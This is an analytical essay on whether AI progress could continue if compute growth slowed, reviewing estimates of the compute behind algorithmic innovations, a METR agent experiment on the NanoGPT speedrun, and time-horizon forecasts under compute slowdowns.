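Many past innovations needed little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

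These amounts are tiny compared with what would be available if compute stopped growing today. But the compute used per innovation has been growing 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. At that rate, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which Barnett says is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025. If the trend continued, the typical innovation would use as much compute as training one of those models between about 2030 and 2033. The trend might not continue if compute stopped growing, because researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more.

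Barnett's figures cover only published successes, leaving out failed experiments, the earlier work each innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. They show that demonstrating a good idea can take little compute, but not how many attempts it takes to find one. They also count every innovation equally, although a few may account for most of the gain.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test that is relevant to whether AI labour could find more ideas with little compute. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. Each further 1% improvement cost people roughly $2,500, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, and more capable agents might do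 better. Still, the results suggest that running more copies of an AI researcher isn't equivalent to having better ones.

### Time horizons when compute grows more slowly

Contrary to Tadepalli, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to research, so AI systems can't speed up progress by supplying more labour. In the long run, methods improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute for experiments. METR's time horizon depends on both training compute and methods, so its growth rate is also proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon would also grow half as fast, and a freeze would eventually end exponential growth in the horizon.

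The paper applies this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month, at a 50% success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years at an 80% success rate.

The researchers checked part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. As the model predicts, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a similar slope for both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text. This result supports the assumed link between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test whether compute is the only input to research. The researchers acknowledge that models other than theirs could also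 predict the straight line.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. The long-run growth rate of efficiency becomes

(λ/β) × [(1 − a) × growth of compute for experiments + a × growth of labour]

where a is the weight on labour. As an illustration, suppose that labour has a weight of one-third, staff grow 2.3-fold a year, compute for experiments grows 3.7-fold and methods improve threefold. If the growth of compute then dropped to zero while staff kept growing, progress would settle at about 1.3x a year. This would still be exponential, but only as long as companies could more than double their staff every year. With constant staff as well, the long-run rate would be zero. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

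Tadepalli uses the same paper to estimate how much of the growth in time horizons came from algorithms. The paper puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, or 1.27 as a continuous rate, while training compute grew 4.5x a year. The share due to algorithms is therefore 1.27/(1.27 + ln 4.5) ≈ 46%, with a range of 31% to 71% because of the uncertainty in the 3.5x estimate.

The 46% share describes past growth, so it can't be applied directly to a freeze in compute. In the paper's own model, algorithms improved only because compute for experiments was growing, so in a freeze the 46% would shrink towards zero too. If it instead continued unchanged, a time horizon that now doubles every 131 days would double about every 285 days, but a forecaster who expects this also has to assume that something else would replace the lost growth in experiments.

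### Disagreements over data and assumptions

Better measurements could settle some of these disagreements. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would give a much better estimate of how quickly research effort has grown.

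Data could also show whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a study would address Whitfill and Wu's contradictory results far better than another calculation from headcounts and estimated compute. But it would cover only a limited range of resources, and researchers might behave differently if they expected the shortage to last for years.

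Tadepalli's results differ from the time-horizon forecast mainly because the two rest on different assumptions about which inputs matter. Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments, and the forecast leaves out the contribution of AI labour. A more precise efficiency rate would therefore not reconcile them. Nor would it reconcile the two formulas for capability, A × T and min(A, T) × T, which can look alike while compute and methods grow together but give opposite predictions if compute stops growing.

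Past data also cannot show whether a lasting compute shortage would lead researchers to methods that work well in small training runs. Academic laboratories already work with little compute, but they borrow models, data and methods from companies whose compute is still growing.
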